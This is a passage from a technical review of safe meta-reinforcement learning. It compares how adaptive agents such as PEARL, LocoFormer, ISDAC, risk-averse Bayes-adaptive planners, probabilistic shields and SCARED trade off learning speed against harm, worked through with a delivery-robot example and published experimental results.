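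A transformer keeps a record of recent steps, rather than compressing the past into one hidden state, and calculates how much each step should influence the next action. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a transformer to control many kinds of walking and wheeled robots. Its six layers each process 128 steps at a time, which lets information from up to 896 steps back, or about 18 seconds of walking, reach the current action. The history continues across resets, so the robot can use what happened before its last fall.

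| Method | Input | What it updates | Output | First step that a contact at step 12 can affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | Data from $K$ complete episodes | The network's weights | A new policy | First step after the $K$ episodes |
| PEARL, original evaluation | Data from all finished episodes | The distribution over $z$, from which it draws one guess | A policy for the guessed task | First step of the next episode |
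| RL² | Current state, last action and last reward | The hidden state | The next action | Step 13 |
| VariBAD | Current state, last action and last reward | The mean and variance of its task description | An action based on state and belief | Step 13 |
| LocoFormer | The stored history of recent steps | The history | Target positions for the joints | Step 13 |

### Finding a target on a semicircle

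Humplik and colleagues show how this difference in timing affects an agent's behaviour. In their test, a simulated robot had to find a target on a semicircle and received a reward only when it came close. They trained PEARL with its published code and compared it with their own "belief agent", which updates at every step. The belief agent has a separate network that learns to predict the task's description, such as the location of the target. That description is available only during training.

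In each episode, the belief agent swept along as much of the semicircle as it could, skipping the parts it had searched in earlier episodes. PEARL went to one possible target per episode until it hit the right one. Humplik and colleagues conclude from the return curves that the belief agent adapted much faster. In their own tests on this task, Rakelly and colleagues reported that PEARL began to adapt after about five episodes on average.

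If the target is equally likely to be in any of eight places, an agent that tries one new place per episode needs 4.5 episodes on average to find it, while an agent that can search four places per episode needs 1.5.

The semicircle test doesn't isolate the timing of updates, because the two agents also learned to infer the task from different training signals. Zintgraf and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in VariBAD's grid, where they programmed a Bayes-optimal search and a posterior-sampling search. Both used the exact belief, so they differed only in how they acted on it. From the second episode onwards, the Bayes-optimal search did as well as an agent that knew the goal. Posterior sampling took six episodes to reach that level, and VariBAD, which had to learn its belief, took three.

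All of these results measure speed rather than harm, and a faster agent is not necessarily safer. Suppose one of the seven wrong places on the semicircle contains glass. Both agents visit places in a random order until they find the target, so each has a 50 percent chance of hitting the glass over the whole search. In the first episode, however, the sweeping agent hits it 39 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for the agent that tries one place. Faster search brings the harm forward without reducing the total, so the sweeping agent looks worse under a standard that applies to every episode, including the first.

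### Counting harm in the objective

Zintgraf and colleagues argue that maximizing return while learning is especially desirable in high-stakes applications such as healthcare, but this holds only if the return accounts for harm. A Bayes-optimal agent reduces its uncertainty only as far as doing so increases its expected return, so it has no reason to learn about a danger that does not lower its return.

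For example, suppose the delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for each of the 10 steps it travels along the corridor, in either lane. The sign again points to the left. If the robot touches glass, it now knows for certain that it has done so. The robot can also spend its first step inspecting the left lane, which reveals where the glass is but earns no reward.

If contact carries no penalty, the Bayes-optimal robot never inspects, because inspecting would lose a step's reward and gain nothing. It also has no reason to leave the glass once it has found it.

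Suppose each contact reduces the robot's return by $\lambda$. If the robot enters without looking, it has a 0.2 chance of making one contact before it switches lanes, so its expected return is $10-0.2\lambda$. If it inspects first, its return is 9, so inspecting is better only when $\lambda > 5$. When $\lambda = 3$, the Bayes-optimal robot checks for glass by driving into the lane, because the designer set the penalty too low to make inspection worthwhile. A limit on the average number of contacts can also permit this behavior. If the limit is 0.1 contacts per episode, the robot has to inspect in at least half of its episodes but can enter without looking in the rest.

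The agent's confidence also affects how careful it is. If the robot believed the sign to be right 99 percent of the time, it would inspect only when the penalty for harm was above 100. That is sensible if the sign is that reliable. But if the robot underestimates how often the sign is wrong, it underestimates the expected harm by the same factor, so even a well-chosen penalty can't make up for overconfidence.

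### Falls in robots without a safety objective

Many adaptive systems have no separate measure of harm, so any safety they gain is a side effect of pursuing reward. Rapid Motor Adaptation, the system for four-legged robots described earlier, is a good test of how much safety this produces. Its reward encourages forward motion at up to 0.35 metres per second and penalizes wasted effort, tilting, slipping feet and hard impacts with the ground. It has no specific penalty for falling, but a training episode ends if the body drops below 28 centimetres or tilts too far, so a robot that falls loses the reward it could have earned in the rest of the episode.

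In simulation, the robot stayed up for an average of 85 percent of the maximum episode length with its adaptation network on and 75 percent with it off. A policy that Kumar and colleagues trained from the start to work without adaptation lasted for 80 percent, so the fairer estimate of the gain is 5 percentage points. Adaptation did not make the robot's steps gentler, as its average ground impact was 4.27, slightly more than the 4.20 of the policy that never adapted. On the physical robot, Kumar and colleagues ran only five trials per condition, and stopped after two if a method failed badly, to limit damage to the robot.

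A recent successor has made the same comparison with more trials on a physical robot. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, built a similar two-network system that estimates changes in the robot's own body, such as a stiff leg or an added load, from the last 0.4 seconds of movement. They ran 10 trials per condition and counted a trial as a failure if the robot fell or any joint moved dangerously fast. Converted from their normalized scores, the results are:

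| Change to the robot | Success, adaptation off | Success, adaptation on | Average time to failure, off | Average time to failure, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front right leg limited to 10% of its range | 0% | 30% | 2 s | 4 s |
| Front right leg limited to 30% of its range | 20% | 80% | 5 s | 13 s |
| 2.5 kg load | 30% | 70% | 6 s | 12 s |
| 5 kg load | 0% | 50% | 4 s | 10 s |

Across all four conditions, the robot failed in 35 of 40 trials without adaptation and in 17 of 40 with it. This is direct evidence that adapting within an episode can prevent damage on real hardware, but the comparison probably overstates the benefit. With adaptation off, the control network still received a description of a normal robot, which was now wrong. A policy trained to act without any description might have failed less often, as it did in Kumar and colleagues' simulations. Li and colleagues' system generally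 did better in simulation than a policy that goes straight from history to action, but they left that policy out of the physical tests. The loads were also within the range used in training, so the results don't cover unfamiliar changes.

The times in the table help explain why adaptation worked. When Li and colleagues added the 5 kg load mid-run, the estimate settled within about 0.4 seconds. Without adaptation, a robot carrying that load lasted about 4 seconds on average, so the estimate settled well before most falls would have happened.

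In tests by Liu and colleagues, the same LocoFormer network adapted within an episode when the robot had time to recover and across episodes when it did not. When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot while it was walking, it tipped forward at first but was walking on three legs within 2 to 3 seconds. They also ran the network on a two-legged robot without ankle motors, which is so unstable that it has very little time to find its balance. This robot fell on its first attempt and walked steadily by the third. The network relied on its memory of the earlier failures, so its adaptation came too late to prevent those falls.

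LocoFormer's reward includes 1 point for each step on which the robot is still "alive". In training, the robot makes as many attempts as fit in a set amount of time, then a final one. If a fall during that time simply starts the next attempt, the robot loses few points by falling early, because it soon begins collecting them again. Whether this kind of reward protects the robot therefore depends on what happens after a fall as well as on the points.

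Slower adaptation can also prevent falls if something else keeps the robot safe while it adapts. In *SHOES* (2026), further training adapted a four-legged robot to wearing shoes and reduced its fall rate from 55.4 to 6.3 percent. This took 30,000 steps, far too many to help a robot recover from a stumble. But a separate component kept the robot's exploration within fixed bounds during training, which caused no hardware damage and required no emergency interventions.

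Kumar and colleagues' system and Li and colleagues' system each produce a single best estimate with no measure of its uncertainty, so neither keeps a belief in the Bayesian sense. In the corridor, a robot like this would record that the glass is on the left, but not whether the probability is 69 or 99 percent. It could correct its behaviour quickly, but it couldn't respond to uncertainty by slowing down or looking for more evidence before taking a risk.

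Walking is also an unusually favourable case for adaptation without a safety objective. A robot that falls can't keep moving forward, so anything that helps it earn reward also tends to keep it upright. Other harms have no such link to reward. In any of these systems, a robot that stepped on someone's foot without losing its balance would lose little or no reward, so there is no reason to expect faster adaptation to prevent this.

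## Judging safety from what the agent knows so far

Reward discourages an agent only from harm that lowers its reward, so some methods give the agent a separate estimate of danger. That estimate has to depend on the information the agent has as well as its location. A delivery robot at the entrance to the corridor can take the left lane fairly safely if it has read a reliable sign pointing left, but if it has seen no sign, it has a 50 percent chance of hitting glass in that lane.

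### The probability of staying safe

Li and colleagues quantify this idea in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*. Their safety value is the probability that the agent never reaches an unsafe state, given its physical state, its belief and the action it is about to take. One violation makes the whole run unsafe, so the value follows the every-step standard.

Let $s^+$ stand for the physical state and the belief together, and let $g(s^+)$ be 1 if the current state is safe and 0 if it is not. The best achievable safety values satisfy a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

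$$Q(s^+,a)=g(s^+)\sum_{o}P(o\mid s^+,a)\,V(s^+_o),\qquad V(s^+)=\max_a Q(s^+,a)$$

Here $o$ is what the agent observes after action $a$: the reward, the next physical state and whether that state is safe. $P(o\mid s^+,a)$ is the probability of that observation, averaged over the tasks the agent thinks possible. The next state, $s^+_o$, includes the agent's belief, updated by Bayes' rule. The maximum in the second equation means the agent will use its updated belief to choose the safest next action, so an action that reveals the hazard can have a high safety value even if it earns no reward.

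Suppose again that the sign points left and is correct 80 percent of the time, so the robot assigns a probability of 0.2 to the glass being in the left lane. Entering the lane with glass is unsafe, and a robot that enters the other lane stays safe from then on. A fire door closes on the entrance after two steps, so the robot must enter a lane by then. On its first step, it can either enter a lane or point a sensor at the left one. The sensor gives the correct reading 90 percent of the time.

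If the robot enters the left lane at once, its safety value is 0.8. If it enters the right lane, the value is 0.2. To find the value of using the sensor, start with the second step:

| Sensor reading | Probability | Belief in glass on the left | Safest second step | Chance of staying safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 0.26 | 0.69 | Enter the right lane | 0.69 |
| Clear | 0.74 | 0.03 | Enter the left lane | 0.97 |

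Weighting the last column by the probabilities gives $0.18+0.72=0.90$. The safest first step is therefore to use the sensor, and the safety value at the entrance with this belief is 0.9. If the sign were right 95 percent of the time, entering the left lane immediately would have a value of 0.95. Using the sensor first would have the same value, because the left lane would still be the better choice even after a reading of "glass".

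The undiscounted equation is hard to use for training. A value of zero everywhere also satisfies it, so repeated updates may not lead to the right answer. Li and colleagues therefore add a discount $\gamma_h$, slightly below 1:

$$Q(s^+,a)=(1-\gamma_h)\,g(s^+)+\gamma_h\,g(s^+)\sum_{o}P(o\mid s^+,a)\,V(s^+_o)$$

This version has only one solution, which is still a probability. If the episode stopped after each step with probability $1-\gamma_h$, whatever the agent did, the discounted value would be the chance that the agent reaches this random stopping time without a violation. Li and colleagues prove that, for any fixed policy, the discounted value approaches the original value as $\gamma_h$ approaches 1.

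For any particular $\gamma_h$, however, distant dangers look less serious than they are. With $\gamma_h=0.99$, a state from which disaster is certain in 10 steps has a value of about 0.10. The value is 0.63 if the disaster is 100 steps away and 0.95 if it is 300 steps away, although disaster is equally certain in all three cases.

### Replacing unsafe actions

Exact beliefs are rarely feasible, so Li and colleagues' algorithm, ISDAC, replaces the belief with the output of a trained encoder. The encoder works like PEARL's, but the history it reads also includes safety readings. At every step, instead of once per episode, the agent draws one set of numbers from the encoder's distribution and passes it to four other components:

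- A task policy proposes an action that should earn reward.
- A safety critic estimates the discounted safety value of that action.
- A safety policy proposes the action with the highest safety value.
- A second critic estimates future reward and helps to train the task policy.

If the safety critic scores the proposed action below $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small number, the agent takes the safety policy's action instead. Training also pushes the task policy towards actions that pass this test, with a Lagrange multiplier scaling the penalty for failing it. In a new task all the weights stay fixed, and the agent adapts only because its history grows.

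With a threshold of 0.85 in the corridor, the rule would block the robot from entering the left lane when it assigns a probability of 0.2 to glass there, and make it use the sensor instead. With the more reliable sign, the rule would allow the same action in the same place. However, the rule does not check whether the replacement action meets the threshold. After a reading of "glass", the best available action has a value of only 0.69, and the robot would take it because nothing else is safer.

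The separate task policy is also necessary. Without it, the robot could wait at the entrance forever if the fire door stayed open, keeping a safety value of 1 but never delivering a cup.

The exact safety value in the theory averages over everything the agent considers possible, but the trained critic receives only numbers drawn from the encoder's distribution, not the distribution's spread. Its input therefore doesn't directly show whether an estimate is confident or one guess among many. For example, a robot that is 80 percent sure the left lane is safe might draw "glass on the right" and score the left lane almost as highly as if it were certain.

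### The HalfCheetah experiments

Li and colleagues tested ISDAC on two benchmarks with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot. The first had two tasks, running forward and running backward, and the robot earned more reward the faster it ran in the right direction. Any speed above 6 counted as unsafe. In the second, each task had its own target speed between 0 and 3, and the safety limit was 1.5, so the robot had to break the limit to reach about half of the targets. They trained on 100 of these tasks and tested on 30 others.

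The comparison included PEARL, which has no safety mechanism, and a version of PEARL with a Lagrange multiplier on expected cost. Over three seeds (training runs with different random starting points), PEARL earned high returns but violated the speed limit severely. Adding the multiplier reduced the violations but did not bring them close to zero. ISDAC kept them near zero in both benchmarks while earning competitive returns. ISDAC performed about as well as PEARL when the target speed was below the limit, and gave up reward to stay safe when the target was above the limit.

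These results show that the method can enforce a limit on every step, but they are weak evidence about adapting to danger. The speed limit was the same in every task of a benchmark, so the agent could learn it during training rather than discover it afterwards. The agent had to infer which way to run or how fast, but these affected only its reward. A rule that capped the robot's speed at 1.5 would have been safe in all 30 test tasks of the second benchmark, whatever the agent believed.

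The experiments also don't isolate the effect of updating within an episode. Both versions of PEARL infer the task from experience too, so the difference in violations may come from the safety critic, the replacement rule or the stricter training objective. A run with the encoder's output frozen at the start of each episode would have separated the effect of updating from these, but Li and colleagues did not report one. They describe adaptation as complete once the agent has collected enough experience, but do not specify whether the violation counts include earlier steps.

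### A hazard that the agent has to identify

An earlier study, *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), used a hazard that did differ between tasks. It simulated a car approaching a person crossing the road, who is either a pedestrian or a Segway rider. The pedestrian can move at up to 2 metres per second in both directions across the road, while the Segway rider can move at up to 8 metres per second but only in one direction. The car updates the probability of each type based on the person's movements. Whenever the probability of one type falls below 0.2, the car stops guarding against that type's movements, and it starts again if the probability recovers.

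The car's safety value depends on both the physical situation and its belief about the person, so the car can plan for what it will learn. In one run, it deliberately turned left to make the person reveal that they were a pedestrian, then passed safely on the other side. The calculation assumes that the person acts adversarially and may behave ambiguously to keep the car uncertain.

Hu and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with each of four methods on a version of the problem small enough to solve almost exactly. They counted a trial as a failure if the vehicle collided or left the road.

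| What the car guards against | Failures, person acts as assumed | Average time, person acts as assumed | Failures, person acts as a type the car has ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the most likely type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% |
| Every type not ruled out, without planning for future learning | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% |
| Every type not ruled out, with planning for future learning | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% |
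| Both types at all times, without learning | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% |

Learning during the encounter made the car faster than constant caution did, but no safer. When the person behaved in a way to which the car had assigned a low probability, learning made the car less safe. Adapting within an episode reduced harm only compared with methods that already allowed some risk.

In a larger version, where the methods had to rely on trained networks, the learning car failed in 5.7 percent of trials and the constantly cautious one in 22.3 percent. The cautious car exceeded the 10-second time limit in another 62.3 percent. But when the person could act as a type the car had ruled out, the learning car failed in 36.4 percent of trials and the cautious car in 8.1 percent.

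In later tests of the same system, failures were far more common when the car's beliefs were wrong. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, ran 20,000 trials, of which 438 were unsafe. In 475 trials the car ruled out a movement that the person then made, and 71 percent of those ended in failure, compared with about 0.5 percent of the rest. Hu then trained a classifier to predict from the starting situation whether the car's inference would be correct. When the car operated only in situations the classifier accepted, failures fell to 107 in 20,000, and inference had still gone wrong in 101 of them. The classifier rejected a little under 5 percent of situations, which a real system would have to hand to a human driver or a more cautious controller.

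### Planning for the worst part of a belief

Some methods fall between the car that guards against both types, regardless of how likely each one is, and the robot that maximizes expected return, regardless of how bad its worst outcomes are. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) distinguishes robust methods, which prepare for the worst task in a set, from risk-sensitive methods, which also consider probabilities. The thesis also separates two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as which lane contains the glass, and shrinks as the agent gathers data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, such as a wheel that occasionally slips, and more data does not reduce it.

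Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, address both with one measure, the conditional value at risk (CVaR). It is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_u(Z)\,du$$

$Z$ is the total return, and $\text{VaR}_u(Z)$ is the return at the boundary of the worst fraction $u$ of outcomes. When $\alpha=1$, the measure is the average return, and smaller values of $\alpha$ make the agent more cautious. The agent plans in the Bayes-adaptive process, where its belief is part of the state, so it considers both the risk of being in a bad task and the risk of bad luck in a good one.

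This changes the behaviour of the Bayes-optimal robot that checked for glass by driving into it. With a penalty of 3 per contact, driving had an expected return of 9.4, compared with 9 for inspecting first, but in the worst fifth of outcomes the robot hits the glass and its return is only 7. For any $\alpha$ of at least 0.2, the measure for driving is $10-0.6/\alpha$. Driving scores less than 9 whenever $\alpha$ is below 0.6, so the robot inspects first.

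Rigter and colleagues show that this is equivalent to planning against an adversary who can multiply the probability of any course of events by up to $1/\alpha$. The adversary can make bad tasks more likely, make bad luck within a task more likely, or do some of both. With $\alpha=0.4$, for example, the robot plans as if the chance of glass on the left were 0.5 instead of 0.2. This gives some protection against overconfidence, but multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero, so the robot remains exposed to hazards it has ruled out completely. The measure also gives no protection if contact with glass doesn't lower the return.

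Their planner searches a tree of possible futures in which the agent, the adversary and chance take turns. They tested it over 2,000 episodes in each of two domains. In a betting game, the agent started with 10 units of money and could place six bets at unknown odds that were probably favourable. A planner that maximized expected return finished with 59.4 on average but nothing in its worst 3 percent of episodes. The risk-averse planner with $\alpha=0.03$ finished with almost exactly 10 every time, which means it hardly bet.

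Another planner in the same test used the same risk measure but replaced the belief with its average, a single win probability of 10/11. It also lost everything in its worst 3 percent of episodes. If the win probability were 10/11, the agent would lose its first two bets about 0.8 percent of the time. Under the full belief, this happens about 5 percent of the time, because the first loss is a sign that the odds are bad.

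In the second domain, a car chose between roads with unknown travel times and earned 80 points minus the time it took. The risk-averse planner with $\alpha=0.03$ scored 23.5 in its worst 3 percent of episodes, compared with 5.6 for the planner that maximized expected return. However, its overall average was lower, at 29.6 compared with 50.2, and it took about 256 seconds to plan each episode, compared with 74. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not scale well, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with episode length. Neither domain contained physical hazards, so the tests show that the method protects against poor returns but do not directly show that it prevents harm.

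*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) is closer to safe exploration. Its agents planned a route across a grid with plenty of data on ordinary cells but only a few observations of the hazard. Two agents minimized the same measure of risk. One used its best estimate of the crash probability and drove into the hazard while it had few observations of it. The other used a set of probabilities consistent with the data and stayed safe throughout. Because the two differed only in how they treated uncertainty, this is good evidence that an agent needs to account for the uncertainty in its estimates as well as the estimates themselves.

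This kind of caution should fade as the agent learns. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) shows that risk-averse values tend to underestimate the true ones, and that the gap narrows as data arrive. However, the agent has to collect those data, and it may avoid the actions that would provide them.

### Limits on believed risk

Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, use a cheaper method that looks only a few steps ahead. Their agent can see which nearby states are unsafe, but doesn't know how reliably its moves work. For each action in each state it keeps a belief about where the action leads, and updates it after every step by counting what happened. From these beliefs it estimates $\bar\rho$, the chance of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps if it takes a given action and then chooses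 as safely as it can. It also estimates the variance $V$ of that risk, and combines the two:

$$\Phi=\bar\rho+\sqrt{\frac{V\,C}{1-C}}$$

The agent can be at least $C$ confident that the true risk is below $\Phi$, although the guarantee is approximate because both estimates are. It blocks every action whose $\Phi$ exceeds a fixed limit. For example, if the expected risk is 5 percent with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and the agent requires 80 percent confidence, $\Phi$ is 15 percent, so a limit of 12 percent blocks the action. The required confidence falls each time the agent returns to the same state. At 50 percent confidence, $\Phi$ is 10 percent, so the agent may take the action even if it has learned nothing new about it. If every action is over the limit, the agent takes the one with the lowest expected risk.

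The main test, BridgeCross, was a grid of 400 cells in which the agent had to cross a narrow bridge between unsafe areas. Each move went as intended 96 percent of the time and in a random other direction otherwise. Mitta and colleagues compared three priors, the beliefs with which the agent starts. The uninformed prior treated all outcomes of a move as equally likely. The pessimistic prior gave the intended outcome a probability of 75 percent, which is too low, and the accurate prior gave it the true 96 percent. The results are averages over 10 agents:

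| Prior | Risk limit | Episodes | Successful crossings | Unsafe visits | Unsafe visits per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 33% | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 | 10.8 |
| Uninformed | 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 | 27.9 |
| Pessimistic | 33% | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 | 6.4 |
| Pessimistic | 1% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Accurate | 1% | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 | 2.9 |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
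| None (standard Q-learning with a penalty) | None | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 | 66.0 |

With a limit of 1 percent, the agent made far fewer unsafe visits under the pessimistic prior than under the accurate one. The pessimistic prior set the chance of slipping in any particular wrong direction at about 6 percent, when the true chance was 1 percent, so the agent stayed one cell further from the edge. The accurate prior with a stricter limit was almost as safe and produced more crossings.

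The uninformed agent had more unsafe visits under the stricter limit. When it first came near an unsafe cell, it estimated that every action had more than a 1 percent risk, so no action met the limit and it picked one at random. If nothing bad happened, that action then had the lowest estimated risk, and the agent chose it on every later visit. In one run the action was "stay", and the agent remained in the same cell until it slipped out by chance.

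In the second test, a Pacman game, Mitta and colleagues kept the uninformed prior and varied how far ahead the agent looked. The ghost caught the agent in 77 of 311 episodes with a two-step horizon and in 68 of 275 with a three-step horizon. Each run ended when the success rate passed 75 percent, so both failure rates are about 25 percent and only the totals can be compared. Each total comes from a single agent. Standard Q-learning lost all 1,500 of its games.

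The agents updated their beliefs after every step and kept them from one episode to the next. The counts cover all of training, so they combine the effects of adapting within and across episodes. They show that the prior can matter as much as the risk limit, but they don't measure how much harm the agents avoided by updating before an episode ended.

### When caution prevents learning

A prior that is too pessimistic can permanently keep an agent from taking a safe action. Suppose the delivery robot may not take risks above 5 percent, and it believes that a ramp will tip it over one time in 16 (6.25 percent), with as much confidence as if it had already seen 16 attempts. Four successful trips would lower its estimate to one in 20, which is within the limit. But the robot can't make the first trip while its estimate is above the limit, so it never gets the evidence that would lower it.

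Something like this may have happened when Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves to BridgeCross. With the pessimistic prior and a limit of 1 percent, the agent crossed the bridge in only 17.6 of 500 episodes, entered unsafe cells in 14.5, and ran out of time in nearly all the others. Raising the limit to 33 percent increased the crossings to 444.7 and the unsafe visits to 38.9. Mitta and colleagues accept that an agent with a strict limit may never test some of the best actions, and they consider this the intended behavior.

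The same problem can arise without explicit risk limits. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans optimally under a belief covering all computable environments, will follow any computable policy given a suitable prior. This "dogmatic prior" gives high probability to a world in which any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever. As long as the agent expects the policy to earn more than some small amount, it never departs from it, and so never learns that departing would not have this effect. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a variant in which the agent treats its own deviation as evidence that it is in a world with low rewards.

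Even a reasonable prior can lead an agent to stop exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) gives an example in which a Bayes-optimal agent must explore early on. If it tries the unfamiliar action at step 100 and gets no reward, trying it again is no longer worth the reward it would give up. The paper also argues that continuing to explore is worse in a dangerous world, because an agent that explores enough to be sure of eventually finding the best behaviour will also eventually destroy or disable itself.

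An agent can overcome excessive caution by learning about a blocked action without taking it. The delivery robot could watch another robot use the ramp, or infer from gentler slopes how it will behave on a steeper one. Mitta and colleagues' agent can't infer an action's effects in one cell from its effects in another, because its beliefs about each action in each cell are independent. Even after making a move safely a thousand times in the middle of the grid, it has learned nothing about the same move near the edge.

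The other option is to accept more risk while data are scarce. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a range for each risk and narrow it as data arrive. Suppose the range for an action is 10 to 30 percent and the limit is 20 percent. A pessimistic agent uses the upper end and blocks the action, while an optimistic agent uses the lower end and allows it. Brorholt and colleagues note that in extreme cases pessimism may prevent all exploration, so the agent can't collect the data that would relax the restriction. The optimistic agent collects those data, but if the true risk is 25 percent, it exceeds the limit every time it takes the action until the lower end rises above 20 percent.

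## Training networks to avoid costs by reading their own history

The agents that Mitta and colleagues and Brorholt and colleagues built estimate the risk of each action and block the action if the estimate is too high. A network can also learn to avoid hazardous actions through training alone, without calculating risks while it acts. RL² and LocoFormer adapt with fixed weights by using a growing history, called the context. This kind of adaptation is called in-context reinforcement learning. If the context includes costs, training on many tasks can teach the network to avoid actions that have led to a cost before.

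### How a fixed network can learn

Suppose the delivery robot returns to a spot in the middle of the room. The network can give "right" a low probability if the robot's history shows that moving right from there led to glass, or a high probability if it led to clear floor. The weights contain a general rule, such as avoiding moves that were followed by a cost, and the history supplies the facts about this particular room.

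RL² acquires such rules by reinforcement learning over many tasks. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, showed that a network can also acquire them by imitation. Their method has three steps:

1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns many tasks separately, and the researchers save everything it does, from its first clumsy episodes to its last skilled ones. Each of these records is a learning history.
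2. A transformer learns to predict each action in these histories from everything that came before it.
3. In a new task, the transformer chooses its own actions, and its own experience takes the place of the recorded history.

For an action $A_t^k$ at step $t$ of episode $k$, training minimizes

$$-\log \pi_\theta(A_t^k\mid S_t^k,H_t^k)$$

where $S_t^k$ is the current state and $H_t^k$ is the history up to that point. This loss is small when the network gives a high probability to the action that the recorded algorithm took. The state alone is not enough to predict that action, because the algorithm behaved differently in episode 500 than in episode 5. To predict well, the network has to work out from the history what the algorithm had already learned and what it would do next.

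The network also copies the timing of the algorithm it imitates. If that algorithm updated its weights only every thirty episodes, its learning history shows it hitting the same piece of glass repeatedly until the update, and a network that imitated it perfectly would do the same. Researchers can make the network improve faster by skipping parts of each history, so that performance improves a lot from one episode to the next, but the histories still contain little improvement within an episode.

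Laskin and colleagues found that the network could learn with less data than the algorithm that produced its histories needed. They name long episodes as the main limitation, because the context has to cover several of them. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) adds that the histories may have to come from thousands of separate training runs, and that the ability to learn from context is unstable and can fade as training continues.

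Nobody knows exactly what such a network computes. Moeini and colleagues describe a widely accepted hypothesis that it runs some reinforcement learning algorithm each time it processes its context. It might instead match the new task to a similar one from training and act accordingly. They favour the learning-algorithm hypothesis partly because Laskin and colleagues' network adapted to slot-machine tasks in which the best choices were the opposite of those in training.

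### SCARED and a budget for every episode

Moeini and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, were the first to study this kind of adaptation with costs. Their method is called SCARED (Safe Contextual Adaptive Reinforcement via Exact-penalty Dual), and it trains by reinforcement learning rather than imitation. The agent spends $K$ episodes in each training task, and its context, which now includes the cost of every step, carries over from one episode to the next. Training looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

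$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}G(\tau_k)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[G_c(\tau_k)]\le d\ \text{ for every } k .$$

Here $G(\tau_k)$ and $G_c(\tau_k)$ are the return and the total cost of episode $k$, and $d$ is the budget. Each episode has to meet the limit separately, so the agent can't explore recklessly in the first episode and make up for it later. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds a shield to SCARED and uses a looser rule that limits only the average cost over all $K$ episodes. If the budget is 1 and five episodes have expected costs of 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0, their average of 0.6 meets the looser rule, but the first episode breaks SCARED's.

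The network also receives the remaining budget as an input. This number starts at $d$, falls by the cost of each step and returns to $d$ after every reset. A robot with a budget of 5 that has touched glass twice therefore sees a 3. The robot can adapt within an episode in a simple way, by becoming more careful as its budget runs out. It can learn where the glass is only from the rest of the context. Because training uses many different budgets, a user can make the agent bolder or more cautious afterwards by changing the starting number.

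### One price for all episodes

The standard way to enforce $K$ separate limits is to give each episode its own Lagrange multiplier. Moeini and colleagues reject this because it would require the same number of episodes in training and testing, and because some multipliers could receive fewer updates than others. In their tests, training with separate multipliers was also less stable.

A single ordinary multiplier has a different problem. With a budget of 1 and expected costs of 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the first episode is 2 over budget and the other four are each 1 under. The differences add up to $-2$, so the agent would receive a bonus instead of a penalty. SCARED prevents this by counting only the overspending:

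$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}G(\tau_k)\Big]-\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_c(\tau_k)]-d\big]_+$$

The notation $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In the example, the penalty is $2\lambda$. The method alternates between improving the policy for the current $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$ according to the worst episode:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\Big[\lambda+\eta\,\max_k\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_c(\tau_k)]-d\big)\Big]_+$$

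where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The agent knows least about a task at the start, so the worst episode will often be the first, and overspending there will push the price up.

This is called an exact penalty because, once $\lambda$ is large enough, the policy that maximizes $L$ also satisfies the limits exactly. In the delivery robot's choice between the wall route and the shortcut, an ordinary multiplier allowed the best mixture only at exactly 8. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability $p$, its expected return is again $6+4p$ and its expected cost $0.5p$. With the exact penalty and the same budget of 0.2, it therefore maximizes

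$$6+4p-\lambda\,[0.5p-0.2]_+$$

For any $\lambda$ above 8, the maximum is at $p=0.4$, the best mixture that the budget allows, so $\lambda$ doesn't have to be set exactly.

Moeini and colleagues prove that if the alternating updates settle on a policy, that policy solves the constrained problem, and that every solution is a point where the updates can settle. The theorem has two main assumptions:

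- Expected return and cost are bounded and change continuously with the policy, and at least one optimal policy stays within the budget. In a room where the agent starts on clear floor, it can always stay within the budget by standing still.
- There is no duality gap, which means that the best result obtainable by pricing the costs equals the best result obtainable under the hard limits.

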